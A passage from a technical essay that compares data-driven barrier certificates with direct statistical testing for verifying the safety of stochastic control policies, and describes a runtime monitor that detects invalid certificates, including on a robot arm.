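Each benchmark used a single random seed, so the table doesn't show how much the bounds vary between data sets. Since the equations are available, one could repeat each benchmark on several hundred data sets and count how often the bound exceeds the true safety probability, which would test the choice ε = 0 directly. There would probably be few false bounds on these benchmarks, because the bounds are far below the simulated values. The test would be more informative for a policy that fails half the time.

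### Testing the policy directly

For data-driven certificates, the results above don't support Samari and colleagues' claim that formal methods remove the need for costly testing after a controller has been designed. A 54% bound is too weak to justify putting a car on the road.

Direct testing means running the policy n times and counting the failures. If all n runs are safe, then with 99% confidence the failure probability is below the q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.01. At this confidence, showing a safety probability of at least 90% takes 44 runs without a failure, 99% takes the 459 mentioned earlier, and 99.9% takes 4,603. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure, 99% takes 662 runs. These numbers do not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the neural network or the smoothness of the dynamics.

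When failures are common, the tester estimates their probability and gives an interval around the estimate. Schön and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, which gives an interval of about 1.6 percentage points on either side for 10,000 runs. The binomial distribution gives an interval about a third as wide from the same runs.

Each certificate used 1,000 transitions, the same amount of data as 200 simulated runs of five steps. If all 200 runs of the car were safe, they would prove with 99% confidence that the average safety probability is at least 97.7%. For Barr3, if 27 of 200 runs from the state (1, 0.5) failed, the number expected from the simulations, the lower bound would be about 80%.

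A longer horizon makes each run longer but does not loosen the statistical bound, so 500 steps per run require the same 459 runs as five steps. But a certificate's guarantee weakens by c at every step. Lengthening the horizon favours certificates only when it becomes unlimited, because no finite run can prove that a system stays safe forever, while a certificate with c = 0 can. Certificates can also be better for very rare failures if the equations are known. Proving a failure probability below one in a million takes about 4.6 million safe runs, but a good certificate might prove it from the equations without any runs.

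Conformal prediction is a related way to use whole runs. Suppose an engineer records the smallest distance to the unsafe set in each of 459 runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, the probability that it comes closer to the unsafe set than every recorded run is at most 1 in 460. This probability averages over the recorded runs as well as the next one, so there is no separate confidence level. The engineer can predict a safety margin as well as whether a run will be safe, but the method doesn't cover the worst initial state either. Casablanca and colleagues mention work by Lindemann and others (2024) on this approach and note that no tool applies it to data-driven verification of stochastic systems.

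### One starting state or all of them

Casablanca and colleagues call Monte Carlo simulation unfit for their problem because its guarantees apply to fixed initial states, whereas Lucid covers a continuous set of initial states. A tester can partly address this objection by drawing a new initial state at random for each run. The result then applies on average over the whole set, but not necessarily to each state in it.

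The average failure probability can be low even if the policy always fails from a few initial states. If 0.1% of the initial states lead to certain failure, 459 random runs miss all of them with a probability of 63%. The lowest safety probability in that case is zero, so no correct certificate can give a positive bound for the whole initial set. However, if the average failure probability is below 1%, fewer than 10% of the initial states can have a failure probability above 10%.

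To cover every initial state by testing, the tester needs a limit on how quickly the safety probability can change between neighbouring states. Gaussian noise provides one. If the average next states from two safe starting points are a distance d apart, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the two next-state distributions overlap enough that the safety probabilities differ by at most d/(σ√(2π)). In the running example, σ is 0.1 and the average next states are half as far apart as the starting points x and x′, so the safety probabilities differ by at most about 2|x − x′|.

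Testing 200 evenly spaced initial states in that example puts every other initial state within 0.0025 of a tested one, so its safety probability is at most half a percentage point lower. To prove a safety probability of at least 99.5% at all 200 points together with 99% confidence, each point needs 1,976 runs without a failure. About 395,000 runs would then prove a safety probability of at least 99% for every initial state, compared with Lucid's 93.07%. This takes far more data than the certificate does, but the guarantee applies to the system itself and has a stated confidence.

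For the overtaking car, the same calculation requires a grid over three variables that is too fine to be practical. The noise in the car's heading has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the limit would allow the safety probability to change by one percentage point over 0.000025 radians. The objection to Monte Carlo is therefore strongest for systems with little noise and many uncertain initial conditions. The certificate also requires a smoothness assumption, but over the whole state space, whereas testing requires it only over the initial set.

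Certificates have practical advantages over test runs. The same transitions can be reused for another initial set, another unsafe region or a longer horizon, and recording each one takes only a single step. A run that ends in a crash may destroy the machine, although single steps from states close to the unsafe set are also risky.

### Where the lost percentage points go

The values of η and c show which part of the proof accounts for most of the loss. For the car with ε = 0, all 46 points of the loss come from η. Either the certificate does not rise steeply enough between the initial set and the unsafe set, or some initial states are actually dangerous. For Lucid's linear system, nearly all of the loss comes from c. In the two-dimensional system, increasing the number of coefficients from 71 to 199 reduced the loss from c by about 12 points, but the loss from η by only about one.

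One cause is the form of the bound. Suppose a vehicle has a 10% chance of failing at every step. The best certificate is 0 at every safe state, with c = 0.1, so it proves nothing over ten steps, although the vehicle's probability of surviving them is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan proposed a drift condition that divides B by a factor α. With α = 1/0.9, that condition gives exactly this probability.

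Chen and colleagues found that this condition is still stricter than necessary. It requires α(1 − β) ≤ 1, where β is the permitted rise, to ensure that the bound on the failure probability never drops below 1 at an unsafe state. But if B is far above 1 at the unsafe states, α can be larger without causing that problem. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the requirement with

B(x)α^(−T) + β(1 + α^(−1) + … + α^(−(T−1))) ≥ 1 for every x in X_u.

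This gave tighter bounds than the older condition in one of the two examples but made no difference in the other, where the older bounds were already tight.

Looking only one step ahead is also restrictive. Policy π₁ from an earlier example moves the state (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0), and then to zero. The squared distance from zero can grow sixteenfold in the first step, so it fails the ordinary condition with c = 0, even though it never grows over two steps. The k-inductive certificates that Samari and colleagues describe let B rise by a limited amount in a single step, as long as it does not rise over any k steps.

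Schön and colleagues say that their bound might not reach the true probability even with unlimited data and coefficients. Bounds from methods that divide the state space into cells converge to the true probability as the cells shrink and the data grow.

The remaining losses come from the computation. In the two-dimensional system, the robustness margin of 0.007 per step accounts for a loss of 3.5 points. For the car, the gaps between lattice points account for a loss of about nine points, as calculated earlier. Schön and colleagues also kept B̄ at 6.1 for every ε in the car example, although the certificates for small ε had smaller norms. The margin depends on B̄, not on the actual norm, so solving the program again with a lower B̄ would have improved some of those bounds with little extra computation.

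### When no certificate turns up

If an engineer needs a safety probability of 70% and the search for a certificate fails, the failure does not show whether the policy is safe.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the system is x⁺ = (w − 0.5)x, with w uniform between −1 and 1. It starts at −0.9 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. The exact safety probability is 76.8%, so the system meets the requirement. But if the engineer searches only among even powers of x, the best choice is B(x) = x⁴. Its average after one step is 0.7625x⁴, so c = 0, and the lower bound on the safety probability is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. The sixth power rises on average and gives no useful bound over 50 steps. The dynamics are known and the system is safe enough, so the bound is too low only because of the choice of functions.

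With an unknown system, simulation or a few real runs should come first, because a single bad starting state is enough to show that a policy is unsafe. The simulations of Barr3 put the safety probability from one initial state at no more than 88%, so no correct certificate can prove 95% for the whole initial set, whatever data or functions it uses. These runs should test the initial states where B is highest and the lattice points whose constraints stop the linear program from improving the bound.

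If the runs look safe, the next step is to set ε to zero and solve again. If the certificate meets the requirement at ε = 0 but not at the intended ε, this suggests that there is too little data or that the formula for ε is too conservative. If the search still fails at ε = 0, the engineer can add coefficients or refine the lattice. A large improvement, like the one from 36.3% to 50.0%, means the functions were too simple. If nothing improves, new transitions near the limiting states may help, because the kernel estimate can also be too pessimistic.

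An engineer can more easily find out why a bound is low when the simulator's equations are known, because they can search for a certificate using the equations as well as samples, as Salamati and colleagues did for the three heated rooms. If the bound is still low when using the equations, the data are not the main problem.

Chen and colleagues note that their approach can also produce upper bounds on a given policy's safety probability. An upper bound of 60% shows that the policy misses the 70% requirement. If the lower bound is 34% and the upper bound is 95%, the policy may meet the requirement, and the certificate needs more work. An upper bound computed from data depends on a valid ε, just as a lower bound does.

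### After deployment

A certificate applies to one closed-loop system. If engineers retrain the policy, or the machine carries a heavier load, the drift condition may no longer hold, and the certified probability no longer applies. But if someone puts a new shelf in a warehouse where a drone flies, the dynamics stay the same, and engineers only need to check that B is at least 1 around the shelf. If B is lower there, they can still use the old transitions to compute a new certificate.

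Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, propose a monitor that tests the drift condition while the system runs. They use the version with c = 0, in which B should not rise on average. The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise:

1. The stake M starts at 1.
2. Before each step, the monitor chooses a bet λ ≥ 0 from the changes in B so far. It bets more if B has risen consistently in recent steps and nothing if B has been falling.
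3. After the step, it multiplies M by 1 + λ(B(x⁺) − B(x)).
4. It raises an alarm if M reaches 1/α.

The bet is never larger than 1/B(x), so the stake can't become negative. If the certificate is valid, the game is not in the gambler's favour, and the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm goes off at a stake of 20, and a run with a valid certificate has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This holds however often the monitor checks, which is what "anytime-valid" means. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so up to five false alarms in 100 runs would be normal.

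Cao and colleagues tested this monitor with 1,000 initial states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. For two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any initial state was 0.9%. They then disturbed one of these systems from step 100, which made its certificate invalid. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82.1% of the initial states, compared with 18.1% for a simpler monitor that always bets 1/B(x). For a third system, whose certificate was invalid from the start, the shares were 79.0% and 24.0% respectively.

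An alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of an accident. In the disturbed system, 47% of runs caused an alarm although none became unsafe. A run can also become unsafe without causing an alarm, and with a weak certificate this is almost unavoidable. If B rises at every step, the cap on the bet prevents the stake from growing faster than B. A run that climbs steadily from B = 0.463, the highest initial value for the overtaking car, to B = 1 can raise the stake to at most 2.2, far below the 20 needed for an alarm. One failure doesn't contradict a certificate that allows 46% of runs to fail. A steady climb can cause an alarm before B reaches 1 only if the run starts with B below α.

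Changing the alarm threshold over time can make the monitor quicker or slower to raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues used a quicker version on a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults by rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force, and stopped the arm when the alarm went off. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. No fault-free run triggered an alarm, although the guarantee for this setting allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs.

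Stopping the arm does not complete a task, and the completion rate fell slightly, from 6.7% to 5.6%. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the policy's outputs, the arm completed 56% of the tasks and left the workspace in one of 180 runs.
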